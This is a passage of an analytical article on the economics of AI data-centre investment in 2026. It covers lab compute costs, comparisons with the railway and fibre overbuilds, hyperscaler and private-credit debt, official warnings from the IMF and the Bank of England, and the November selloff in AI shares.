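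However, the owners of the data centres would have lost up to two thirds of the rent Anthropic paid them. Serving customers cost Anthropic at most about 18 cents per dollar of revenue. If every AI seller spent only that share of its revenue on compute, their combined sales would have to reach about $2.7 trillion a year, instead of $970 billion, to pay for two years of hyperscaler spending. A halt in progress could therefore make the labs more profitable but leave Nvidia's other customers with empty data centres.

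It would probably not be quite that bad. Once the best models stopped improving, rivals and open-weight models would catch up and prices would fall. Customers would then use more AI for the same money, and more of each dollar they spent would go to compute. But the labs' large margins would shrink, and the extra use might take years to fill the capacity that research no longer used.

The whole industry depends less on research than Anthropic does. Activant, an investment firm, says that inference accounts for about two thirds of all AI compute, up from one third in 2023, and for more than half of the computing on CoreWeave's chips. Labs could still use most of their own compute for research, because they are not the only users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced labs, including those inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half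 of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, though their share was growing.

### The labs are planning for stronger AI

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an automated research "intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Many of the data centres companies were planning that autumn will also open around March 2028. If OpenAI succeeds, it will want as much compute as it can get for its automated researchers, but it will owe Microsoft, Oracle and others for the capacity even if it fails.

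Anthropic is making a similar bet. In October, Mowshowitz described its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. Anthropic warns in its updated prospectus that it "may imminently" reach its safety policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress, Rijo reports. According to 吕, the threshold is a year of AI progress at twice the 2018 to 2024 pace. Anthropic had not concluded that any existing model had reached it.

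A prospectus has to warn investors about risks, and labs benefit from sounding close to a breakthrough. Still, both companies have signed contracts that make little sense if they expect to keep selling today's models. Cahn also thinks the pursuit of AGI is driving companies to keep spending, according to the Big Technology Podcast. Huang may regard such milestones as senseless, but some of his largest customers are buying compute to reach them.

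On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It would use the time to improve security and alignment (making sure that a model does what its developers intend). A month earlier, Mowshowitz had understood from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did.

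The six-week delay is weak evidence that Anthropic can do without better models. Smaller research projects are continuing, and the company still has to pay for its compute. But most of its revenue comes from models less than six months old, and six weeks is nearly a quarter of that time. A much longer pause would properly test Huang's claim by showing how fast sales can grow when the models stay the same.

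### Why counting on progress may be reasonable

Relying on better AI is less reckless when progress tends to exceed expectations, as it has lately. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026 and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Todd was more optimistic than most, and he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September.

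Sales forecasts have also been too low. In August 2025, the bank Citi expected AI sales to grow from $43 billion that year to $780 billion in 2030, according to Morningstar's *A $400 billion bonanza*. At a constant growth rate, sales would have reached about $77 billion in 2026. Exponential View found that the market was approaching $200 billion by August 2026, although it may have counted more kinds of sales than Citi did.

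An investor who refused to count on better models at the end of 2025 would have missed most of this growth. Slower progress could still be useful. If agents became reliable enough for accountants and lawyers to use them as heavily as programmers do, sales could rise several times over without AGI.

There are two reasons for caution. Todd found that AI company leaders, who sign the contracts, had been slightly too optimistic, unlike other forecasters. Progress on tests also has to turn into sales before the chips wear out. If OpenAI builds its automated researcher in 2031 instead of 2028, it will have been right about the technology, but most of the chips companies bought in 2026 will have reached the end of their five-year lives.

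The hyperscalers can adjust their plans more easily than the labs. They will buy many of the chips for 2027 only after seeing sales from late 2026 and early 2027, so some of the $1.3 trillion will depend on growth that has already happened by then. Land, power and buildings are harder to postpone because companies secure them years ahead.

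## Can a useful and profitable technology still be overbuilt?

Companies can build too much of a useful and profitable technology because they decide how much to build years before they know how many customers they will have. This happened with British railways in the 1840s and American fibre-optic networks around 2000. Both carried more traffic every year, but their investors lost a lot of money. A glut of AI data centres would probably end sooner than the fibre glut did, but it could still be very expensive.

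### How a shortage becomes a glut

In a shortage, rents are high and each new data centre looks profitable. Many companies order capacity at once, without knowing how much their rivals are ordering, and it arrives two or three years later. If capacity then exceeds what customers want at the old rent, owners of new data centres cut rents to fill them, and owners of older ones have to do the same or lose tenants.

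In the invented example below, a hall of chips takes two years to build. Each year, companies order enough halls to cover the current shortage, ignoring those already under construction.

| Year | Growth slows: halls wanted | Halls built | Growth continues: halls wanted | Halls built |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 120 | 100 | 120 | 100 |
| 2 | 150 | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| 3 | 180 | 120 | 180 | 120 |
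| 4 | 200 | 170 | 210 | 170 |
| 5 | 210 | 230 | 240 | 230 |
| 6 | 220 | 260 | 270 | 270 |

In both cases, every hall is full for the first four years. If growth continues, supply matches demand by the sixth year. If growth slows, 40 halls are surplus by then, even though customers want more halls every year.

Kress's statement that every cloud company was using all of its Nvidia compute is therefore consistent with both a lasting boom and the years just before a glut. Full use of existing chips is evidence that companies did not order too many two years ago, but it is much weaker evidence that the data centres still under construction will be needed.

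A company that sees the glut coming may build anyway, because if it cancels its data halls and its rivals don't, rents will still fall and it will have fewer customers.

Rents can also fall far, because most of a data centre's cost has already been spent when it opens. The one-gigawatt data centre described earlier needs about $13.1 billion of rent a year to be a good investment, but its owner would rather accept $2 billion, which more than covers the electricity, than leave it empty. Rents can stay low even after a bankruptcy, because a buyer who pays $10 billion for a $60 billion data centre can make money at rents that would ruin its competitors.

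### British railways in the 1840s

The best early British railways paid dividends of about 10% a year when government bonds paid about 3%. Between 1844 and 1847 Parliament authorised more than 9,000 miles of new line, over four times the length of the existing network. Companies never built about a third of it. Even so, the economic historian Brian Mitchell estimated railway investment at about £44 million in 1847, or around 7% of national income.

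Investors typically paid a small deposit for their shares and owed the rest in instalments as construction went on. Share prices peaked in 1845 and construction in 1847, so many people were still paying for track long after their shares had started to fall. Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute contracts also require payments to continue whatever happens to the market.

Passenger journeys and the railway companies' total revenue both roughly doubled between 1845 and 1850, but the network grew about two and a half times, so revenue per mile fell by roughly a fifth. Railway shares about doubled in price in the two years before their peak, then lost around two thirds of their value by 1850.

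Britain kept about 6,000 miles of railway, and trains still run on much of it. Many of the lines duplicated each other, because rival companies had connected the same towns, and they went on doing so for decades. The economic historian Mark Casson estimated that a better-planned network could have provided the same service in 1914 with about 13,000 miles of line instead of 20,000.

### American fibre from 1996 to 2002

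American telecom companies invested more than $500 billion, most of it borrowed, in fibre, switches and wireless networks between 1996 and 2001. That was about 1% of US GDP each year. By the end of the boom, less than 3% of the installed fibre was carrying traffic. That figure overstates the waste, because digging a trench costs far more than putting extra strands in it, so it made sense to lay some spare ones.

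Many builders believed a claim, spread by the telecom company WorldCom, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, then researchers at AT&T, found that it was roughly doubling each year. Over four years, traffic would grow about 25,000-fold at the claimed rate, compared with 16-fold if it doubled annually. New equipment was also letting each strand carry many times more data, so companies needed fewer strands than they had planned for.

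By July 2002 the telecom industry had lost about $2 trillion of market value and nearly 500,000 jobs, according to Michael Powell, then head of the American telecom regulator. WorldCom went bankrupt that month. Global Crossing, which had laid cables around the world and listed $22 billion of assets, sold a 61.5% stake in itself for $250 million after going bankrupt.

Internet users did much better than the investors. Prices on some busy routes fell by about 90% within a few years, and video companies later filled much of the spare fibre.

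Fast growth in demand does not by itself prevent overbuilding. During the fibre boom, demand doubled every year, but most of the network still went unused. AI sales have grown faster than that, but hyperscalers' spending is also rising very quickly, and newer chips do far more work per dollar.

### How AI differs

AI companies already have customers for nearly all of their working chips, while most of the fibre laid during the telecom boom had none. This is the biggest difference between the two booms and the best reason to doubt that AI will repeat the earlier one. On this point AI is closer to the railways, which had plenty of passengers but still earned too little to justify what they cost to build.

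The largest buyers of chips are also very profitable. Moody's chief credit officer, Atsi Sheth, said the big cloud companies had entered the boom with ample cash, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the *Wall Street Journal*. That makes them much less likely to go bankrupt than the young telecom companies were, but they can still overbuild. Some of the most profitable British railways built unprofitable branch lines to keep rivals out of their territory, and their shareholders paid for it.

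Power shortages slow construction, which gives demand time to catch up. If the shortage lasts through 2028, as Morgan Stanley estimated, many planned data centres will open late or never. The shortage is probably the strongest protection against a glut in the next year or two. But companies are trying hard to fix it, and if they succeed, delayed projects could open at the same time as newer ones.

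Chips age much faster than track or fibre. Ten years after a $60 billion data centre opened, its original chips would be gone and its buildings and power systems would be halfway through their lives, so about $10 billion of the investment would be left. Society would also keep any power lines built for the site, the models trained there and whatever people had learned about using them.

The best argument that a glut would not last also rests on the short life of chips. Suppose the industry has 40% more capacity than customers want at a profitable rent. If companies stop buying chips and retire a fifth of the original ones each year, while demand grows by 10% a year, the surplus would nearly disappear after one year and become a shortage by the second. Lower rents would also reduce the surplus, because labs could afford more research and customers would find new uses for cheap agents.

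However, owners would have little reason to retire chips during a glut, when power and space would be easier to find. If they retired none, the same surplus would last three to four years, which is most of a chip's useful life. Companies would also keep receiving chips they had already ordered. The labs pay for some of their research with investors' money, and investors could stop providing it just when data centre owners most needed tenants.

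Even a short glut would be costly for short-lived assets. Two bad years take up 40% of a chip's five-year life, but only 7% of the life of a cable that lasts 30 years. If a one-gigawatt data centre had to halve the $13.3 billion annual rent it charges for two years, it would lose $13.3 billion, or 22% of what it cost to build.

### Who lent the money?

Hyperscalers paid for most of the early building from their own profits, but they now also borrow heavily. The Bank of England expects their AI-related bond sales to more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 38% of the nearly $800 billion that Kress expected the five largest to spend, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same companies.

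Those bonds make up about 8% of bonds sold by companies with investment-grade credit ratings. In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026), Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), puts the share at 10%, up from less than 1% two years earlier. The IMF may be counting different bonds or a different period.

The Bank of England also estimated that hyperscalers' debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion. The total includes existing debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026). It covers Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX, and is not an estimate of losses (Faisal, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, 2026).

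Four trillion dollars is probably at least five years of these companies' cash from operations, since Epoch AI expected that cash to fall below their capital spending in the third quarter of 2026. They won't have to pay it all at once, because some of the leases run for decades, and they get something in return, such as the use of a building. But they will still owe the rent if the building turns out to be useless.

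Much of this borrowing goes through separate companies set up for a single project. In October 2025, for example, Meta arranged about $27 billion for its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the venture, and Meta owns 20% and rents the site. Meta can leave after four years, but it has promised to compensate the investors, up to a limit, if the site is then worth less than an agreed amount. Meta would therefore bear the first part of a loss and the investors the rest. An outsider could easily miss Meta's share because the debt isn't on its balance sheet.

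Neoclouds depend on lenders much more than companies like Microsoft do. CoreWeave's $846 million of net interest in the third quarter comes to $3.4 billion a year. At a 9% interest rate, which is a guess, that implies about $38 billion of debt, or more than two and a half years of revenue at its latest rate. If AI capacity turned out to be overbuilt, CoreWeave's lenders would be in trouble well before Microsoft's.

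Some of the lenders are private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies. In January 2026, researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, estimated that such loans to AI-related companies totaled more than $200 billion, up from almost nothing a few years earlier. They found that these companies paid about the same interest as other borrowers, even though their share prices implied extraordinary growth. They suggested that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating the profits.

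If a glut came, shareholders in labs, neoclouds and chipmakers would probably lose first and most. Lenders to neoclouds and data-centre developers would come next. Most hyperscaler bonds would probably still pay in full. The losses would ultimately reach many people who never chose to invest in AI, because pension funds and insurers own the shares and bonds and invest in private credit.

The losses could also spread to borrowers who have nothing to do with AI. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) points out that private credit funds have promised some companies loans on demand. If many of them asked for the money at once, the funds might have to cut lending to others that needed it.

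The Bank of England thinks AI companies' demand for capital may already be pushing up interest rates worldwide. Higher rates would hurt data centres too. If investors wanted an 11% return instead of 9%, the rent that a one-gigawatt data centre needs would rise from $13.1 billion to $13.9 billion a year, which is more than OpenAI agreed to pay Oracle.

### How much growth depends on the building

The Bank of England estimated that AI investment accounted for half of US economic growth in the first half of 2025, The Edge Singapore reported. A rough estimate for 2026 can start with hyperscalers' capital spending, which rose by about $350 billion, from roughly $450 billion in 2025. That increase is about 1.1% of a $31 trillion economy.

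Not all of the extra spending counts towards American growth, because some of the data centres are abroad and many of the chips come from Asia. If four fifths of the spending took place in the United States and half of that went on imports, it added about 0.45 percentage points to growth. The IMF expects the US economy to grow by 2.3% in 2026 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*), so AI building would account for about a fifth of that growth. If imports were not subtracted, the share would be about two fifths. Neither figure includes power stations, neoclouds' own spending or purchases by people whose AI shares have gone up.

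Spending adds to growth only when it rises. If hyperscalers spent $800 billion again in 2027, they would add nothing to that year's growth. If they cut back to $450 billion, they would subtract about 0.45 points, on the same assumptions.

Other countries would suffer too. The IMF raised its forecast for world growth in 2026 from 3.0% to 3.1%, largely because of AI investment (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). The upgrades were especially large for countries that supply the hardware, including South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. South Korea's exports in September were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网.

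### The official warnings

In October 2026 the IMF estimated what would happen if AI disappointed investors and spending collapsed. World output would be 1.1% lower by 2028 and American output 1.8% lower, according to 中财网's *IMF预警AI泡沫破裂风险 全球增长前景蒙上阴影* (2026). 凤凰网 instead reports that world growth in 2028 would be up to 1.3 percentage points lower. If growth would otherwise be about 3.4%, as the IMF forecasts for 2027, it could fall to about 2.1%. That would be a serious slowdown, but much milder than 2009, when the world economy shrank.

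In this scenario, American output would fall by more than the lost construction, because falling share prices would make people feel poorer and spend less, and trade would suffer too. The IMF stressed that the scenario was not a forecast and did not say how likely it was.

The IMF also described two better outcomes. In one, AI spreads widely and raises productivity without much inflation. In the other, AI works as promised but chipmakers can't keep up, so inflation and interest rates rise before the gains arrive. The second is closest to what was happening in late 2026. The shortage could still turn into a glut if companies responded by ordering too much.

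Circular deals could make a crash worse. Vamvakidis and Wu report that the IMF reviewed 14 of them since 2023, in which AI companies received about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt and promised $1.4 trillion of future business in return. If one of these companies got into trouble, its suppliers would expect less revenue, its shares would lose value, and its debt would be less likely to be repaid. Jason Wu of the IMF called this a "triple whammy" (Stan, 2026, *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*).

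Banks would probably survive a severe recession, though some would be badly weakened. In the IMF's stress test, banks holding 22% of the world's banking assets ended up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. The test covers a general crisis, not an AI crash in particular.

US Treasury officials called the IMF too pessimistic and pointed to record share prices and strong output, according to 中财网's *IMF警告AI投资泡沫风险 呼吁全球合作稳增长* (2026). Record share prices are weak evidence against a bubble, because bubbles also produce them. Strong output is better evidence, although part of it comes from the AI buildout that the IMF worries could stop.

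In EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026), Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warns about overvaluation and also about trouble if profits arrive late. A company that borrows for five years to buy chips that last five years can go bankrupt if strong demand for its computing doesn't come until the sixth year.

In its November report, the Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said trouble in one market was increasingly likely to spread to others. Earlier that month, companies on the Nasdaq, an American stock exchange with many technology firms, had lost more than $4 trillion of value in one week, according to Dow Jones. Some hedge funds made the fall worse by cutting their borrowing, but the fall did little damage to other markets, and prices partly recovered. This is mildly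 reassuring about a fall in share prices, but it is much weaker evidence about a glut, in which tenants would stop paying rent and the owners of data centres could no longer repay their loans.

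## How did analysts, investors and skeptics respond?

Investors welcomed Nvidia's August forecast and drove its shares to a record on 6 October. By 20 November the shares had lost almost half their value, even though Nvidia had sold more than it forecast. Investors were also reacting to interest rates, politics and trouble at Nvidia, so much of the movement in the shares had little to do with Huang's claim that AI was already profitable. It is hard to tell how much each factor mattered.

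### August: the forecast and the claim

Nvidia's shares rose more than 4% in after-hours trading on 26 August, Gerut reported. The company was worth over $5 trillion, so the rise added roughly $200 billion to its value. Melissa Otto, who heads research at S&P Global's Visible Alpha, attributed the rise to Nvidia's forecast that revenue would grow by 70% in fiscal 2028. Analysts had expected growth of about 44%, to $570 billion, while the forecast implied revenue of $690 billion to $700 billion.

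Otto's explanation is plausible, but the rise was small for such a large surprise. At Nvidia's operating margin that quarter, the extra revenue would add roughly $80 billion to profit in fiscal 2028 alone. Investors therefore paid about $2.50 for each extra dollar of yearly profit. Either they had already expected more than analysts' published forecasts, or they doubted that the extra profit would last.

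None of the analysts Gerut quoted replied to Huang's claim about profitable AI. Dan Ives, an analyst at Yorkville Ives, came closer to addressing it. He said that "monetization is happening quicker than expected", although he thought worries about debt would remain (quoted in Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business…*). But his evidence was demand for Nvidia's products, which measures customers' spending rather than their earnings.

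Estrada thought Nvidia had given skeptics their "toughest rebuttal yet", partly because hyperscalers accounted for only 55% of its data-centre sales. A wider range of customers protects Nvidia if Microsoft or Amazon cuts back, but less so if AI demand falls everywhere, because its other customers include neoclouds, some of which rent their chips to hyperscalers and labs.

Among the more doubtful commentators, Chhabra of Forrester came closest to answering Huang's claim when he urged businesses to look for measurable value. Birmingham had objected just before the call that customers' returns were unknown, and nine months earlier Burry had made his argument about how long chips last. Skeptics such as Zitron could examine the labs' profits much more closely in the autumn, once Anthropic had published its prospectus.

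### September and October: an early warning

Capital Economics, a research firm, was much gloomier on 14 September. Its chief adviser on financial markets, John Higgins, saw "plenty of signs" that AI was in the late stages of a bubble, according to CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?*. The firm's best guess was that the bubble would begin to burst in 2027, and it expected the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to fall at least 20% from its peak that year.

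One of the firm's reasons was that investors expected leading AI companies' earnings to grow far faster than the American economy had been growing. A senior economist there compared this to the dot-com bubble. For example, suppose AI companies' profits equal 2% of national income and investors expect them to grow 30% a year for ten years, while the economy grows 5% a year. The profits would then reach about 17% of national income. The increase would have to come out of wages and other companies' profits, unless AI made the whole economy grow much faster.

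This is a good argument that such growth must end, but it doesn't show when. AI companies also sell worldwide, so the American economy is an imperfect benchmark. The argument fits the firm's earlier suspicion that any bubble might be in earnings more than in valuations.

Two days after the warning, the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates for the first time in over three years. NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) notes that this makes borrowing to build data centres more expensive.

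By late October, China's STAR 50 index of technology shares had already fallen about 40% from its mid-year peak, Sterling reported. Investors in China had turned pessimistic before those in America, where Nvidia's shares did not peak until October. However, the index includes companies outside AI, and Chinese companies have different customers and face different export rules, so its fall is weak evidence about whether American data centres will pay off.

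### The first American fall

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections on 3 November. Two days later, the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5%, its largest one-day drop in 19 months. Nvidia fell 9.3%, and the chipmakers AMD and Micron each lost more than 17%, according to Radar Digital's *Nasdaq falls 5.52% and enters correction amid AI stock selloff* (2026).

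*AI fears overtake Democratic sweep as Nasdaq enters correction territory* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that investors expected more regulation of data centres and more oversight from Congress. Voters had overwhelmingly backed moratoriums on data centres, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026).

A ban on new data centres would reduce chip sales even if every existing data centre were making money. It might help the owners of existing data centres by keeping out competitors, as the power shortage does. So a fall in chipmakers' shares after the election does not imply that investors had stopped believing AI was profitable.

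### What fund managers told Bank of America

The clearest evidence of investors' views comes from Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers. Between 6 and 12 November, 169 managers who together managed $461 billion responded, according to Eastmoney's Chinese account of the results, *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026).

Fund managers' net overweight in technology, as measured by Bank of America, fell from 37% in October to 12%, the largest monthly drop since June 2006. A fund is overweight in technology if technology makes up a larger share of its holdings than of its benchmark index. The net figure is the share of managers who are overweight minus the share who are underweight.

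| Invented example, per 100 managers | Overweight | Neutral | Underweight | Net overweight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| October | 52 | 33 | 15 | 37 |
| November | 38 | 36 | 26 | 12 |

More managers still favoured technology than avoided it, but the margin had fallen from 37 to 12 percentage points. These figures don't measure technology's share of their holdings.

They had also become more worried about spending, with a record net 38% saying companies were investing too much. Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026), a Russian summary of some of the October answers, shows a striking change in a single month.

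| Share of managers who | October | November |
|---|---:|---:|
| expect a big technology company to cut capital spending within six months | 30% | 52% |
| call an AI bubble the biggest risk | 23% | 34% |

The managers had last ranked an AI bubble as their top risk in the summer. In September and October, more of them worried about a disorderly rise in bond yields, the interest rates that governments and companies pay to borrow, than about a bubble.

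The 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut, but overall spending could still rise. If one of the five largest cut its spending by $20 billion in 2027 and the other four each added $130 billion, their combined spending would rise from $800 billion to $1.3 trillion, as Kress forecast. Investors might still take the first cut as a sign that others would follow.

Only 16% of fund managers wanted companies to raise capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026). Another 42% wanted companies to strengthen their finances, and 33% wanted them to return more money to shareholders. Michael Hartnett, the bank's lead strategist, summed up the results as "pause AI capex".

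Much of the worry was about debt. When Bank of America asked managers where a credit crisis was most likely to start, 38% chose hyperscalers' bonds and 30% chose private credit. This is surprising, because hyperscalers are far safer borrowers than most companies that use private credit. The managers may have been thinking of how much hyperscalers were borrowing rather than how likely they were to default.

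Yet the managers were hardly preparing for a crash. Only 3% expected a recession, and they held 3.6% of their assets in cash, down from 3.9%. If AI building accounts for about a fifth of American growth, as estimated earlier, a sudden stop would seriously weaken the economy. Most managers must therefore have expected spending to slow gradually, or other industries to make up the difference.

Hartnett thought investors were not yet fearful enough for technology shares to be a bargain. In the past, the best time to buy them had come after fund managers went underweight. A pessimistic survey can therefore come shortly before prices recover, and it is a poor guide to whether the pessimists are right.

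The survey also counts managers rather than the money they move, so a manager who goes from slightly overweight to neutral affects the result as much as one who sells half a fund's technology shares. In the week to 11 November, investors still put a net $2.6 billion into technology funds. But some large investors acted on their doubts. Third Point, a hedge fund, reduced its holdings in chipmakers, data-centre companies and hyperscalers. Standard Chartered, a bank, reduced its exposure to chip shares in October but looked for bargains among American technology shares in early November.

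Stringham interprets the survey as a sign that investors had begun to "separate spending from results", not that they thought AI was worthless. That seems right, since managers can think AI is useful, and even profitable for the labs, and still think companies are building too much of it.

### Nvidia beats its forecast and its shares fall

Nvidia announced Huang's resignation on 12 November, and its board voted unanimously to reinstate him on 23 November, according to *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026). Neither event bears on whether his claim was true, because neither changed what labs charge, what they pay for compute or what data centres earn. But they did make Nvidia's share price harder to interpret, since investors also care who runs the company.

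Nvidia reported its third-quarter results on 17 November, with Kress as interim chief executive. Revenue was $115.8 billion, 103% higher than a year earlier and 7% above the middle of its forecast. Data-centre revenue rose by 110% to $107.6 billion. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Nvidia also raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70% to about 75%. That implies revenue of about $740 billion, $170 billion more than analysts had expected before the August call.

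Nvidia's shares rose almost 5% overnight, according to Shoffman's *Nvidia Q3 results beat expectations amid leadership concerns* (2026), but the gain did not last through the next day's trading. The shares fell in every session from 12 to 20 November, losing 28% in total, according to ifeng's *英伟达暴跌14%，Anthropic IPO次日险破发，AI交易雪崩，纳指跌超5%！发生了什么？* (2026). The last of those weeks was their worst since October 2008.

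Chuck Carlson, chief executive of Horizon Investment Services, thought the quarter might be among the best any company had ever reported. He had hoped that Anthropic's initial public offering, due two days later, would calm investors.

### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic's IPO was the largest ever. The company sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for $93.5 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports $81.3 billion, which appears to leave out 147 million extra shares that the banks running the sale had the option to buy. Even the lower figure exceeds the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June.

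Anthropic's shares reached $115.10 soon after trading began on 19 November. They closed at just over $97, 17% above the IPO price, on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) reports that the closing price valued the company at $1.3 trillion. The next day the shares fell to within five cents of $83 before closing at $88.91.

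Mark Hackett, chief market strategist at Nationwide, told Axios that the flotation had quickly become a turning point for sentiment and dragged down other AI shares. But investors who bought at the offer price were still up 7% after two days, in one of the worst weeks for technology shares in years. Those who bought near the first day's high had lost over 20%.

Anthropic did very well out of the share sale. The money it raised would cover every payment its contracts require in the year to September 2027, so it can keep paying its landlords for longer if revenue falls short. Much of the risk has passed to the new shareholders.

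The sale is weak evidence for Huang's claim, because investors were paying mainly for growth that had not happened yet. A $1.3 trillion valuation is about 19 times Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. Under the assumptions behind PitchBook's earlier estimate for a $965 billion valuation, Anthropic would need revenue of about $465 billion to $605 billion in 2030 to justify $1.3 trillion, or seven to nine times the third-quarter rate.

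### Why did AI shares fall on 20 November?

On 20 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.3%, bringing its loss for the week to 10%, the worst since March 2020. Companies that supply or rent out AI equipment fell much further than the hyperscalers that buy most of it.

| Company | Business | Fall on 20 November |
|---|---|---:|
| Nebius | Neocloud | 16% |
| Nvidia | Chips | 14% |
| Micron | Memory | 14% |
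| AMD | Chips | 13% |
| CoreWeave | Neocloud | 12% |
| Broadcom | Chips | 12% |
| Meta | Hyperscaler | 5.9% |
| Caterpillar | Generators and machinery | 5% |
| Amazon | Hyperscaler | 4.1% |

This is consistent with investors fearing the building boom would slow. If Amazon spends $50 billion less on data centres, its suppliers lose $50 billion of sales, while Amazon keeps the cash. If investors had instead decided AI was useless, Amazon's and Meta's shares would probably have fallen further, since the companies would be left with the data centres they had already built. But hyperscalers have large older businesses that make their shares steadier, so the pattern is only suggestive.

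Interest rates were another common explanation. Shares are a claim on a company's future profits, and investors pay less for them when higher rates let them earn more elsewhere. An investor who wants 8% a year would pay $46 million today for $100 million of profit in ten years, but one who wants 9% would pay $42 million, almost 9% less. For $100 million due next year, the difference would be only 1%. Higher rates therefore hurt companies most when their profits lie far in the future, as AI labs' mostly do.

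Interest rates probably contributed to the fall over several weeks, because inflation had been higher than expected and traders were betting on another rise in December. But rates do not explain the fall on 20 November well, because the yield on ten-year American government bonds dropped that day by about 0.11 percentage points, to around 4.94%, as investors moved money into safer assets.

Trouble at individual companies also contributed to the fall in share prices. That day, Reuters reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining possible accounting issues at Nvidia, including a change in how it divides its revenue between countries. The investigation does not mean that Nvidia broke any rules. Nvidia's shares were down more than 6% before the Reuters report and more than 10% after it, so the report could explain at most part of the fall. AMD's shares had been falling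 since the day before, when Hunterbrook, a firm that bets on share prices falling, published a critical report about the company.

Nvidia's own problems can't explain the whole slump. By 20 November, its shares were 47.5% below their peak and 28% below their price just before Huang's resignation, so they must have lost about 27% between 6 October and 11 November. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks many chipmakers, also fell 27% from early October to 16 November. Before Huang left, investors seem to have treated Nvidia much like other chip companies.

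Some of the selling was probably a reaction to earlier selling. Many funds owned the same AI shares, some of them with borrowed money, and falling prices can force such funds to sell more. Bill Northey, an investment director at U.S. Bank, thought sentiment had mattered more than companies' underlying business that day, but he expected the business to matter more over a longer period.

NPR also reports fears that circular financing could spread one company's trouble to others. But the investor it interviewed, Hank Smith of Haverford Trust, did not expect a repeat of the dot-com bust. He said large technology companies were unlikely to fail the way many dot-com firms did, and that AI's prospects were "not based on a pie in the sky". He was less sure that investors would get the large returns they hoped for, and thought AI shares could stay out of favour through 2027.

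Smith's view best fits the companies' accounts. Amazon and Nvidia were making large profits, and Anthropic was close to breaking even. That makes a wave of bankruptcies among the largest companies unlikely, but it does not justify any particular share price.

### A partial recovery

The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq, rose more than 6% on 23 November, the day Nvidia reinstated Huang. Such a large one-day change is hard to attribute to new information about AI's long-term profits. Two days later, American shares fell steeply in the morning and then recovered most of their losses (ABC News, *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026*, 2026).

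The Nasdaq 100 ended November at 27,065, down more than 4% for the month and nearly 14% from its October peak. It was still up 7.2% for the year, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026).

AI shares rose again on 1 December. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) quotes the technology analyst Luke Lango, who thought sellers were "running out of ammunition" because bad news had stopped pushing prices to new lows. The next day Nvidia fell more than 3% as investors moved money from technology into health care and other cheaper shares. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) reports that members of Congress had said Huang's explanations had not convinced them, and that the portfolio manager Jed Ellerbroek said investors were struggling to judge how much that mattered.

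By then the ten-year yield was back above 5%, and traders were almost certain that the Federal Reserve would raise rates again the following week. On 4 December the Nasdaq 100 fell another 2.6%, to 26,887, with Nvidia leading the decline, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks closed lower; Technology lags while Health Care leads the rally* (2026). The index was then about 14% below its peak. The recovery had stalled, but investors were not panicking as they had on 20 November.

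At its 20 November close, the S&P 500 was less than 12% below its 6 October level. Capital Economics had predicted that the bubble would burst in 2027 and that the index would fall 20%, so if this was that bursting, it came early and was still fairly small.

### How sales and doubt rose together

Nvidia's business was stronger in November than in August by almost every measure except its share price.

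| Nvidia | August results | November results |
|---|---:|---:|
| Quarterly revenue, $ billion | 96.2 | 115.8 |
| Quarterly net income, $ billion | 59.7 | 65.3 |
| Forecast growth in fiscal 2028 | 70% | 75% |
| Market value, $ trillion | over 5 | about 3 on 20 November |
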